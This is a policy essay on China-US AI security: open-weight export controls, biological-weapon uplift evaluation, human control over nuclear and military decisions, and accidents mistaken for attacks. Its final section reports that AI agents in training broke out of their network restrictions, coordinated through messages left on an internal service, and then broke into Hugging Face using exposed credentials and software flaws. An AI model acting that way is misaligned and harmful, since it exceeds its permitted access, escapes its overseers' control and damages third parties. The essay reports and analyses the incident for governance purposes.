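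The discussion became more concrete in 2026. At a meeting that a court within China's Supreme People's Court convened in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of rules for open-source technology. Developers of basic technology would only have to file papers with a regulator, frontier technology would face a security assessment and export controls, and companies would generally not publish anything at the core of national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, suggested a negative list that would bar developers from publishing model weights that people could use to work out how to make biological or chemical weapons, or to find flaws in computer systems. Huang's list would be easier to enforce than Xiao's proposal, because a regulator can examine a model before release and does not have to identify a hacker afterwards. But almost any good programming model can find some flaws,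 so without a threshold the list would forbid most of what Chinese companies publish.

The companies have also begun to act. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested the model with vetted security partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Two weeks is long enough to repair some serious flaws the model has already found, but far too short for every hospital to install the repairs before the weights are available to everyone. Still, a Chinese company publicly accepted hacking ability as a reason to delay a release, which is part of what the London scientists had asked for. In October, Wagner and Lindblad (2026) reported curbs on cyber offence at Kimi as well in *AI Safety in China*.

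The Chinese government's most important step so far is a draft rule that the commerce ministry proposed on 16 October. It would add 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In early July, FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) had relayed a Reuters report that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese models, a month after Washington imposed them on Anthropic's. By then the ministry had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced Chinese models.

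According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the draft rules would require an export licence for a model's weights and core technology if its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations, if it had at least two trillion parameters, or if it ranked among the world's top ten on any of several measures. The largest Chinese training runs had used about a fifth of the computation threshold, and only four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, met the parameter threshold. The top-ten criterion could cover many more models, since rankings differ and the draft does not specify which one to use.

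The ministry's explanation closely resembles Bessent's. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes the ministry's concern that AI able to write and modify malicious code by itself could be used against critical infrastructure or defence systems. The ministry said that, in the hands of non-state actors, such technology could threaten both national security and "the shared security of humanity".

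The draft's effect on open weights is much less clear. It exempts technology that is already public, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that exports involving open-source AI could get automatic licences. Companies would have to register these exports, so the government would know about them in advance and could object. Wagner and Lindblad concluded that the controls were "not the end of open weight". Export controls also do nothing about criminals inside China. ChinaTalk thinks the rules on frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property, and that state security is the main purpose only for other items, such as cyber tools and training data.

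The exemption may even speed up some releases. ChinaTalk points out that a company with a model above the thresholds has a reason to publish it before the rule becomes final, because the controls would then not apply to it.

Webster infers that Beijing has not yet found the danger of open releases unacceptable, since it could stop them and has not. He gives two reasons why it may wait longer than outsiders expect. First, China was already very vulnerable to foreign hackers, so better AI tools add less risk than they would in a well-defended country. Second, Chinese models trail American ones by about six months, so officials may expect a new danger to appear in the United States first, leaving them time to block a release. The second reason holds only if the lag stays long enough for a ministry to act and someone notices the danger in the American model before a Chinese company publishes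 its own.

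## Biological and chemical weapons

The scientists who met in London in April 2026 expected biological misuse to follow the same course as cyberattacks, but more slowly. Making a biological weapon takes specialist knowledge, suitable materials and laboratory skills that usually take years to learn. Experts in both countries fear that an AI model could replace some of the specialists by explaining the science and helping a beginner work out why an attempt failed.

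AI could also make the weapon itself more dangerous. In the *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, more than 35 experts warn that AI tools could help to design pathogens worse than any in nature and could weaken defences, for example by helping a pathogen to resist treatment or evade disease monitoring. They think this could become feasible within a few years without better safeguards, though they acknowledge that building a virus from an AI design is not easy.

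A pathogen released anywhere threatens both China and the United States, because infected people travel before they know they are ill. A government can hack its rival and stay fairly safe itself, but it can't count on a contagious disease staying in one country. Most of the experts' work is about biology because toxic chemicals do not pass from person to person, so a small group would have to make and spread a great deal of a chemical to harm a whole society.

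The evidence that AI already helps is strongest for written tasks. According to the London statement, as published by Tsinghua AIR, leading models went in two years from scoring well below PhD-level experts to beating them on open-ended questions, laboratory planning and troubleshooting. In controlled studies, people wrote much better virology protocols with the models than with internet access alone. By mid-2025 models could also help non-experts with "some steps of laboratory work". Completing some steps falls far short of making a weapon, and a good plan is easier to write than to carry out. Researchers cannot safely test whether AI would help someone make a weapon, so they use harmless substitutes and estimate the rest.

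### Uplift and content tests

Uplift is the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from an AI model, compared with the tools already available. The comparison matters because textbooks and search engines already teach a good deal of biology. American evaluators have tried to measure uplift, while the older Chinese evaluations mainly checked whether a model produced prohibited content.

The two methods can give opposite results. In a hypothetical test, evaluators ask 2,000 novices to complete the same harmless laboratory step. Half may use web search, and the other half may use the AI model. If 10 of the 1,000 web search users and 30 of the 1,000 model users complete the step, the uplift is 20 per 1,000.

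Suppose another model only repeats a textbook paragraph about a dangerous pathogen. It may fail a content test because the subject is forbidden. But if 10 of 1,000 novices complete the step with its help, the same number as with web search, the model provides no uplift. It is more dangerous for the test to pass a model that does provide uplift, which could happen if the model never names a pathogen but helps a novice find out why an experiment keeps failing.

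Uplift figures are easy to misread too. In the example, the first model tripled the success rate, but 970 of the 1,000 people using it still failed. If all 30 who succeeded fail at a later step, the model has not led to any extra weapons. In a smaller study with 100 people in each group, the same rates would mean three successes against one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Once people can download a capable open-weight model, it becomes one of the "tools already available" and so part of the baseline for judging the next model. Each new model might then add little to the last one, while the series as a whole greatly increased what a novice could do. Evaluators can detect this cumulative increase by also comparing new models with a fixed baseline, such as the internet before capable open-weight models existed.

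Content tests are still useful because they are quick and cheap enough to run on every new version, while an uplift study needs many volunteers and close supervision. They also show whether a model refuses direct requests for help with a weapon. But users can train refusals out of an open-weight model, so a good result is weak evidence of what the model could do afterwards.

NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) adds a third kind of test, which measures a model's capability without human volunteers. ("AIxBio" is the experts' shorthand for the overlap between AI and biology.) NTI warns that none of the three measures biological risk directly. To estimate that risk, evaluators also need to know who the attackers might be, what obstacles they face and whether the model removes them. A high score on a knowledge test may not indicate much risk if the attackers still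 lack materials or practical skill. A low score is reassuring only if the evaluators tried hard to get the model's best performance.

### Chinese official texts on AI and biology

Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 Chinese and American documents and found "quite strong overlap" in naming biological and chemical weapons as a danger, although the Chinese texts mentioned it less often. The two sides differed more in how they classified it. CAICT, the think tank under China's industry ministry, tested models on more than 20 items and put hazardous chemicals under "content security", as a breach of laws and regulations, alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's 2023 executive order compared how much AI and the internet help people develop such weapons, and weighed AI's help against its value for defence.

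In 2024, the Chinese standards committee TC260 mentioned the use of AI to create chemical or biological weapons in an updated safety standard, then removed the mention in a later draft. Siddiqui and colleagues do not explain why. The committee had probably not stopped worrying, because its voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework, first published that September, warned that AI could lower the barriers to such weapons. But companies use the standard to decide what to test, so leaving the danger out of it probably had more practical effect than including it in the framework.

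Version 2.0 of the framework, from 2025, contained the warning about weapons knowledge that Li Qiang drew on for his glossary. The Carnegie Endowment notes that this version separately treated wider access to biological information as a problem of scientific ethics.

Chinese regulators were still using the language of ethics a year later. Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* reports that on 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong of the Cyberspace Administration said AI had lowered barriers to entry in biology and genetics. She warned that more researchers might therefore break ethical rules, and the newspaper's account does not mention weapons. Wagner and Lindblad nevertheless put "AIxBio risks" in the headline of their newsletter that month. An American biosecurity expert could easily read more into that phrase than Wang was reported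 to have said.

Two weeks later, a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry how it assessed the risk of people using AI to make biological weapons. According to Beijing Daily, the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that China took all kinds of AI risk seriously and was working to prevent misuse. He pointed to version 3.0 of the framework, published the day before, and called for the United Nations to lead on governance. He did not mention biology. In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 singles out automated cyberattacks, digital dangers spreading into the physical world and AI that improves itself, but not biological weapons.

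By late 2026, Chinese official texts had recognised the danger for two years, but officials had said little in public about how serious they thought it was or how they would measure it. They may have been indifferent, or cautious about a subject that touches on state weapons programmes, and Guo's answer is consistent with either explanation.

Chinese scientists and companies speak more plainly. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led the World Internet Conference expert report that proposed emergency procedures. According to Concordia AI, the report also mentions the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The regulator that runs the conference has therefore at least been presented with this concern. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that Tencent, Huawei and Alibaba presented a paper at the conference that rated AI's ability to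 design pathogens as a high risk to public health.

In November 2026 Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, told a scientific meeting in Hong Kong that models would soon be good enough at biology to make serious harm possible. An ninh Thủ đô's *Giám đốc khoa học của Tencent cảnh báo* quotes him as saying that Chinese companies, and any others that release open models, must take this seriously. Days earlier Tencent had said that its new model, Hy4, was well below the company's threshold for high biological risk. A threshold for ability is much closer to the American approach than a list of forbidden subjects. But Tencent set the threshold and judged its own model against it. Yao had worked at OpenAI before joining Tencent in 2025, so some of this agreement may come from researchers moving between the two countries.

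### What the unofficial groups propose

Chinese experts took part in all three main unofficial efforts on this danger. The signatories of the 2025 statement include Andrew Yao, Zeng Yi, Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Zhang Weiwen of Tianjin University's biosafety centre. The American signatories include the Harvard geneticist George Church and Anjali Gopal of Anthropic. Zhang's signature matters because most Chinese scientists who sign joint statements on catastrophic AI risk study computing rather than disease. The statement calls for "technical guardrails" but does not describe them in detail.

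The London scientists wanted China, the United States and other leading AI countries to build their own capacity to test models for biological uplift to both experts and novices. Oversight would get stricter as the danger rose, just as laboratories take more precautions with more dangerous microbes. The authorities would be able to test the most worrying models early. Until defences improved, only vetted users, such as researchers at approved institutions, would have access to the most dangerous biological abilities and data.

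Developers cannot vet the users of open-weight models, so the scientists recommended removing the most dangerous biological knowledge from these models' training data. They said this could slow the spread of dangerous abilities but would not be a lasting solution by itself. Tencent says it took a similar approach to cyberattacks with Hy4, removing data on exploiting software flaws. Biology may be harder, as Yao Shunyu acknowledged, because it is difficult to separate knowledge that helps a doctor from knowledge that helps an attacker.

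The third effort grew out of a dialogue on military AI that INHR, an organisation with an office in Geneva, runs with the Center for a New American Security in Washington. The dialogue's biology working group first met in May 2024, with Chinese, American and other participants. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) contains 20 measures endorsed by 14 organisations. Four of the organisations are Chinese or partly Chinese: Concordia AI, the Horizon Insights Center, Tianjin University's biosafety centre and a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Experts from the Center for a New American Security helped draft the recommendations, but the Center has a policy of not endorsing such texts.

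INHR asks governments to make safety tests of high-risk models routine and to name an official contact for other governments on AI and biology. It also wants a way to give scientific advice to members of the Biological Weapons Convention. It asks governments only to "consider" limits on open models, for instance on the weights of models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. The mild wording probably made it easier for organisations from both countries to sign, but a government could follow the advice without changing anything. One heading refers to "chem-bio threats", but none of the 20 measures deals specifically with chemicals.

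INHR and the London scientists both recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and similar genetic material. Companies make this material to order for laboratories, and screening means checking what was ordered and by whom. INHR's recommendation also covers the machines that let laboratories make the material themselves. Screening has wide support in the United States. GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* says that both the heads of major AI companies and AI sceptics want it strengthened, and asks lawmakers to make it compulsory.

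Screening suits two rivals unusually well because neither has to reveal how capable its models are. It also works whether the attacker used an American model, a Chinese one or none at all. But it needs wide participation, since a customer refused by one supplier can try a less careful one abroad. The 2025 statement also warns that AI could help people get around the checks.

### Whether test results are too sensitive to share

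Edelman said on Brookings' podcast that Chinese participants were among those who had raised AI-assisted bioterrorism as "an area of real concern". He gave no names or details, but his account fits the Chinese signatures on the public statements. Tsinghua CISS confirms that misuse by non-state actors was a main topic when it met Brookings in Munich in February 2026. Edelman was much less sure that Trump and Xi could discuss something so sensitive, calling it "a pretty tall order".

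The subject is also sensitive among technical experts. Detailed test results could show a terrorist which model gives the most help, and with which task. They could also show a rival government how far a country's models have advanced, or expose a weakness in a company's safeguards. Both governments therefore have good reasons to keep detailed results secret, even if they want to stop the same attackers.

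NTI and Concordia AI are trying to get around this with a working group for people who test models' biological abilities in China, the United States, Britain and the European Union. Members may discuss only lawfully public information, and only in general terms. They may not share exact prompts, ways around safeguards, biological protocols or unpublished data. The group keeps its membership list private and will not itself test or certify models.

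These rules exclude the results that governments would most like to see, but much of the confusion between evaluators doesn't involve secrets. Two teams can get different scores from the same model because one let it reason for longer, and NTI notes that evaluators do not always report this setting. The group plans a common reporting template to show such differences. According to NTI, the group will also examine what evidence evaluators require and at what point they think a result calls for action.

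The group also plans an exercise in which members consider the same published or hypothetical result and decide whether to release a model. If Chinese and American evaluators reach different decisions, the exercise should help show whether they read the evidence differently, imagine different attackers or accept different amounts of risk. Neither side would have to disclose a secret result.

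## AI in nuclear command and military decisions

Nuclear command was the first subject on which the Chinese and American presidents agreed to limit what AI may do, even though governments guard their nuclear command systems at least as closely as the results of biological tests.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of people, sensors, computers and radio links that a country uses to detect an attack, decide whether to answer with nuclear weapons, and send the order to its forces. Satellites and radars provide early warning, and analysts work out whether a signal is a missile and where it is heading. Officers brief the leader on the options, and planners match weapons to targets. If the leader decides to fire, a coded order goes out to submarines, bombers and missile crews.

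AI could pick out a missile's heat in satellite images, compare that with intelligence reports, recommend a response, choose the targets or, at the extreme, send the launch order itself. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), Qi Haotian of Peking University thinks the extreme case distracts from a harder problem. He argues that militaries embed AI at many points in systems that people and machines run together, so its role is not simply a matter of "controlling the button".

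### From a false warning to a nuclear war

False warnings of nuclear attack are older than modern AI. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was an error, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. He was right; sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. An AI system could have compared the satellite data with other sensor data in seconds, but it might not have taken into account how unlikely a first strike with only five missiles was.

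Even a very accurate system can mislead a leader when the event it looks for almost never happens. A system that checks for an attack once a minute and raises a false alarm once in a million checks will still raise one about every two years. Real nuclear attacks are far rarer than that, so an alarm is almost certainly false, even though the system gets 99.9999% of its checks right. A leader who hears only the percentage may trust the alarm far too much. Developers also have no data from real nuclear missile attacks to train the system on, so they must rely on tests and simulations.

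A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and one from a nearby submarine can arrive much sooner. After detection and briefing, the leader may have only a few minutes to decide. AI could speed up the analysis and leave more time for thought, but Qi fears it will instead shorten decisions and make escalation more likely. The outcome depends on how militaries use the time they save, and a country that expects its rival to move faster has a reason to act sooner.

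Qi also worries that leaders will rely too heavily on a system's recommendations in a crisis, even though its training data may be flawed or an enemy may have fed it false information.

AI could make nuclear war more likely even if neither country used it in its own command system. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. Qi writes that if AI helped the stronger side find the other's hidden missiles and submarines, the stronger side might be tempted to destroy them first. The weaker side might then feel it had to use its weapons or lose them. Human control over launch would not remove this danger, because people can panic. Qi proposes mutual promises not to use nuclear weapons first, which would require a bigger change from the United States because China already makes that promise.

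These arguments are mostly inferences about systems that neither government describes in public. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. AI might also prevent some mistakes. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese member of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, said in Brookings' public webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that AI gives commanders better information very quickly but also adds uncertainties that could lead to escalation.

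### The Lima understanding

When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024), a Xinhua text carried by China's Ministry of Commerce, has the same sentence with "stressed" in place of "affirmed".

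In the American readout, the leaders also stress the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", a statement missing from the Chinese readout. The omission is odd because, as Qi notes, Beijing has repeatedly urged major powers to treat military AI with prudence and responsibility. Both readouts also include general support for international cooperation on AI, but the nuclear sentence is their only shared statement on military use.

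That sentence does not mention AI, though both governments placed it in a passage about AI. A separate Xinhua notice, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), makes the link explicit with the words "human control, instead of AI". The Chinese-language dispatch, by the Xinhua reporters 韩 and 杨, is slightly ambiguous because its grammar also allows the reading that the two countries should uphold a decision to have humans control the weapons' use. The official English version supports the American reading.

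The understanding covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The leaders did not sign a treaty, and each government published its own summary of their conversation. *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) refers to decisions to "deploy" the weapons, which in military language could include moving them into position, but neither summary goes that far. The leaders did not mention early warning, analysis, advice or targeting. They also did not define "control" or set up a way to check compliance.

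The promise was also easy to make, since few leaders would want to give a machine their authority to start a nuclear war. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan stressed that it was the first such statement by the two countries. The promise could still be useful later. If a general proposed automatic retaliation because the enemy might kill the country's leaders first, opponents could point to what their own president had said in Lima.

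Colin Kahl, who led the American side of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, has given some support to its claim that it laid the groundwork for the presidents' agreement in Lima. He told Brookings' audience that the dialogue's members had already found they agreed on human control of nuclear launches, and that the presidents then "endorsed this principle". Andrew Forrest, whose foundation pays for the dialogue, went further and credited its glossary with the progress. The glossary came out three months before the Lima meeting, but the timing alone cannot show that it influenced either president.

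### "Human control" in three hard cases

Suppose an AI system reports incoming missiles with 98% confidence and recommends immediate retaliation, and the president, who has six minutes to decide, approves. Both countries could say that the Lima principle was respected because a human made the decision, even though the president may have done little more than accept the system's recommendation.

The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground on Military Use* (2024) raises the same doubt about Lavender, an Israeli system that identifies targets for human operators to approve. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a paper by members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, Sun Chenghao writes in his reply to Sisson that in many systems nominally under human control, the person's role is often only "formal approval or symbolic oversight". He wants governments to be able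 to demonstrate that the control is real.

One reasonable test of human control is whether the president could have refused the AI system's recommendation. To refuse, the president would need some evidence that did not come from the system, an adviser able to question its conclusion, and enough time to listen. Leaders already had very little time before AI, so a short deadline alone does not prove that the machine was in control. AI makes the problem worse if it turns conflicting signals into one confident recommendation and the president never learns that they conflicted.

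In the second case, the AI only filters satellite data, removing what it classifies as noise and passing the rest to human analysts. People make every later decision, but they cannot overrule the removal of data they never saw. If the system discards the signs that a launch is a scheduled test, the people relying on its output may reason well and still reach the wrong conclusion.

Sun's rules do not settle this case. He distinguishes systems that need a person's approval for each action ("human in the loop"), systems that a person supervises and can stop ("on the loop"), and systems that act without either ("out of the loop"). He argues that nuclear command should always be in or on the loop, while some surveillance could gradually move out of it because it does not directly trigger lethal action. Early warning is both surveillance and part of nuclear command, so a government could let a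 filter run unsupervised by classifying it as surveillance. Keeping the discarded data and having analysts regularly check samples of it would reduce the danger without banning the filter.

The third case, a cyberattack on command systems, falls outside the Lima wording. If one country's hackers disabled the other's military communications, humans on both sides would still control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the victim's leader might be unable to send an order or learn whether missiles were coming. The victim could mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear war. Sun notes that nuclear and conventional missions can share satellite channels, so this could happen even if the hackers were targeting only conventional forces.

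Kahl, a former under secretary of defense, proposes a way to fill this gap in his reply to Sisson. He would add a mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command systems. Taken literally, the pledge would still allow human hackers to do the same damage without AI, and the victim might never find out whether AI had been used. A ban on all interference would be easier to apply, but both militaries would have to give up more.

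### Sun Chenghao's proposal

Shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Sun (2026) proposed ways for the two countries to build on the principle they agreed to in Lima in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*. Sun suggests that they first encourage other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, to adopt the principle, and says they could also promote it jointly at the United Nations. Britain and France had already joined the United States in a similar commitment in 2022, so Russia would be the most important addition of the three.

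He would also extend the principle to other "strategic systems with high deterrence potential". He doesn't name any and says unofficial talks should start by defining the term. It might cover long-range conventional missiles, anti-satellite weapons or the most destructive cyber tools. This would be much harder to agree on than the Lima statement, because countries expect to use some of these weapons in a conventional war and want them to act quickly.

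The proposal would also add operational rules. Experts would divide nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps, from deployment to the final decision, and identify the risks of AI at each one. For a missile warning, the rules might allow AI to flag a launch but require people to confirm it with a second kind of sensor, and forbid AI to recommend retaliation. Unlike the Lima sentence, such rules would address the problems of a leader having six minutes to decide and of AI filtering the information that leader receives.

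Sun calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command "unrealistic" and says the two sides should also consider the technology's possible benefits. He does not elaborate, but one difficulty is that a complete ban would cover software that sorts images, predicts when a radar will fail or detects intruders in a network, and some of these uses make a mistaken launch less likely. Neither government could easily confirm that the other had removed all such software. Sun instead looks for red lines around particular uses. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also wants the official talks to cover red lines in nuclear command, according to AI Safety in China.

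Sun expects little openness about nuclear forces in the near future and advises the governments to strengthen principles they already share before "rushing into substantive military dialogues". But his operational rules would require such a dialogue, because writing rules for each step of a system requires knowing roughly how it works. Unofficial experts could draft these rules for an imaginary country, and the governments could later compare the draft with their real systems in private.

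### What other experts have proposed

The Brookings–Tsinghua group uses imaginary countries in its war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designs the games, told a Brookings audience that some of the first scenarios combined AI with nuclear weapons. She wrote them so that players could not tell whether the country that had an accident was China or the United States. In later games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. Lu recalled that nearly all the participants kept stressing the need for a human in the loop. Experts who choose to spend years in such a dialogue may be more cautious than the officers who would manage a real crisis, so the games are better evidence of what the experts agree on than of what either military would do.

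In the group's 2025 paper, Melanie Sisson of Brookings divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases. It begins with a technical failure or a government's decision, which leads to an action, then to effects such as deaths or damage, and finally to the harmed country's response, which may also use AI and start the cycle again. Sisson wants governments to agree on a way to rank the possible causes, and describes three methods without preferring any. Governments could multiply each cause's probability by its seriousness, though there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities. They could also count the foreseeable scenarios, or start with the technology closest to use. Sun prefers combining methods, because a ranking by readiness could miss a technology that matures suddenly.

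In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, her part of the same paper, Xiao (2025) stresses how much strategic rivalry limits real cooperation. Both she and Sun want "red lines", but Sun means military uses of AI that both countries should forbid, while Xiao means subjects too sensitive for the countries to work on together, and she wants neither country to keep adding to them. A delegate who agreed to "discuss red lines" without saying which kind could be agreeing to discuss either.

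American specialists had suggested practical measures well before Lima. In a paper on confidence-building measures, CNAS (2021) recommended transparency, notification and monitoring to lower the risk of accidental conflict. Kahl's list follows the same approach. The two militaries would notify each other of exercises with drone swarms and exchange documents on how they test AI, but not the code. They would also promise not to fake each other's official messages with AI and agree on ways to check that a voice or text is genuine.

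Kahl's most concrete rule would require a person to authorise any use of a weapon in routine peacetime encounters, such as one country's fighter intercepting the other's aircraft. This is clearer than "human control", but it needs an exception or an explanation for the automatic guns that many warships carry, which shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor can react.

American policy already sets some limits. A Defense Department directive, which Qi cites as an example of restraint, requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, though the Pentagon decides what is appropriate. The directive also subjects some of these weapons to senior review. In *Bessent*, Frudd (2026) mentions two bills, neither of which Congress has passed, that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June 2026 to preserve human accountability and judgment as the military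 adopts AI.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Scott Bessent described the result on CNBC the next day, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by SI, and that SI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

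Bessent's three phrases describe different agreements. The first covers every military decision, and the second covers only major actions. The third might require a person only at the start. All three are broader than the Lima statement because they include conventional war, but their requirement is weaker, since Biden and Xi spoke of human control and Bessent spoke only of involvement. A president who approves a machine's recommendation in six minutes is plainly involved in the decision but may not control it.

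The Chinese wording is broader still, with Xi calling for AI always to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He had used almost the same phrase about AI development in general at the White House in September, as the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026) reported. His words would cover military AI, so they are compatible with Bessent's, but they do not confirm a separate agreement about military action, and no written statement from the talks contains one. Bessent is also Treasury secretary, so other officials would have to turn his account into military orders.

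On 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". This was a change of tone from September, when he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the governments would negotiate them. 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, reports that Trump told NBC the two leaders favoured at least minimal limits. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions.

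Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, where they could have tried to bring Russia into the Lima principle. According to KJZZ, the three agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

### What counts as "major", and who could check

A nuclear strike or an invasion is clearly a major military action, and an AI system's order for spare parts is not. Cases in between are harder to classify. An uncrewed boat that sank one patrol vessel in the South China Sea would use little force but could start a war, and a cyberattack could cut off a city's electricity without firing a weapon. A definition based only on the size of the force would miss both, while one based on consequences would require commanders to predict how the enemy will react.

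The word "launched" is just as uncertain. A general might order a thousand drones into battle and let them choose their own targets for a week. Because a human launched the operation, it would satisfy Bessent's last phrase, though not necessarily his first. Both armed forces are preparing for something close to this. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command seven weeks before Bessent's interview, and Liao told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. Liao also warned that unless governments define which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure may come to depend on AI recommendations.

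Neither country could easily check whether the other was complying. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but not the software that advises the officer inside it. Kahl points out that a drone with AI can look exactly like one without it, and that the same software may run on civilian and military networks. Inspectors would have to see so much that either government might suspect them of spying or of looking for weaknesses to attack. A log showing that an officer had approved a strike would help only if the other side believed nobody had altered it, and it could not show how carefully the officer had considered the decision.

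Lu sees a warning in earlier attempts to agree on responsible behaviour in cyberspace, where countries accused each other of breaking the rules because they could not verify what others did. He told Brookings' audience that technical safety work offers easier common ground. In the same discussion, in January 2025, Schneider said the United States had published policies on how its forces may use AI, while the dialogue was still waiting for comparable public documents from China. Qi cites a Chinese position paper on military AI, but the commitments he quotes are general, such as prudence and responsibility. More detailed published rules would not prove that officers obey them in a war, but they would let each side see what the other means by human control. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained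 how the Shenzhen understanding would work.

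## Accidents mistaken for attacks, and the incident channel

Chinese and American experts fear that an AI system in one country could cause damage in the other without anyone ordering it, and that the second country would mistake the damage for an attack and retaliate. Keeping people in charge of military decisions would not prevent a crisis that starts this way.

### From malfunction to retaliation

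In the same article that proposed negative lists, Xiao describes how an accident could grow into a security crisis. An AI system malfunctions, or an agent goes beyond its task, and something stops working in the other country. Officials there have little time or information to tell a technical failure from a deliberate attack. Distrust makes them assume an attack, and they retaliate. AI Safety in China summarises a similar warning from a Tsinghua scholar, who wants the two countries to rehearse such accidents in joint or parallel exercises.

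In the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, Sisson's four-phase crisis and Schneider's early war games also allowed for an accidental beginning.

The scenario could begin without advanced AI. In 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread much faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of computers. A capable AI agent makes such accidents more confusing, because it can choose a target its owners never thought of and break in as a skilled team of hackers would. The later steps need only connected computers, slow investigations and two governments that distrust each other. AI would matter again at the end if a country let software retaliate automatically.

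The accident can also happen in the country that believes it is under attack. Xiao's examples include a false warning and a misclassification, as in the nuclear false alarms of the Cold War. In that case nothing has happened on the other side, so the other government has nothing to report and can help only if asked.

Retaliation is especially dangerous after an accident because the country that caused it may not know it did. If Chinese hackers disabled an American power company in retaliation for an accident Washington had never heard of, Americans would see the attack as an unprovoked first strike.

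### The Hugging Face incident

The closest real case is the intrusion by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI later reconstructed the events with help from outside investigators in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

The trouble began two months earlier, on 8 May, when OpenAI gave an agent in training a task that required files from the internet, which the agent could not reach. It tried to break through the restriction and failed. Four days later another agent, which needed a file about proteins, left a note on an internal software service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and wrote their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May some agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access around that time.

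In late June, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability took control of the same service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. The staff on call traced the activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. The managers handling incidents still did not understand the importance of the message board.

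The agents reached the internet again the next day through a different flaw. They were being tested on breaking into software, and they guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke in using login details that some Hugging Face users had left exposed online, along with flaws in the company's own systems. They ran code in 41 parts of its data-processing system, obtained more login details and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code.

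Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. On 16 July, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack from start to finish. The company did not know which model the agent used and had reported the attack to law enforcement.

Its investigators had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and separate real damage from decoys. The commercial models they tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own computers. Xiao credits the Chinese model with helping to contain the agents, but Hugging Face says it used the model to analyse the evidence.

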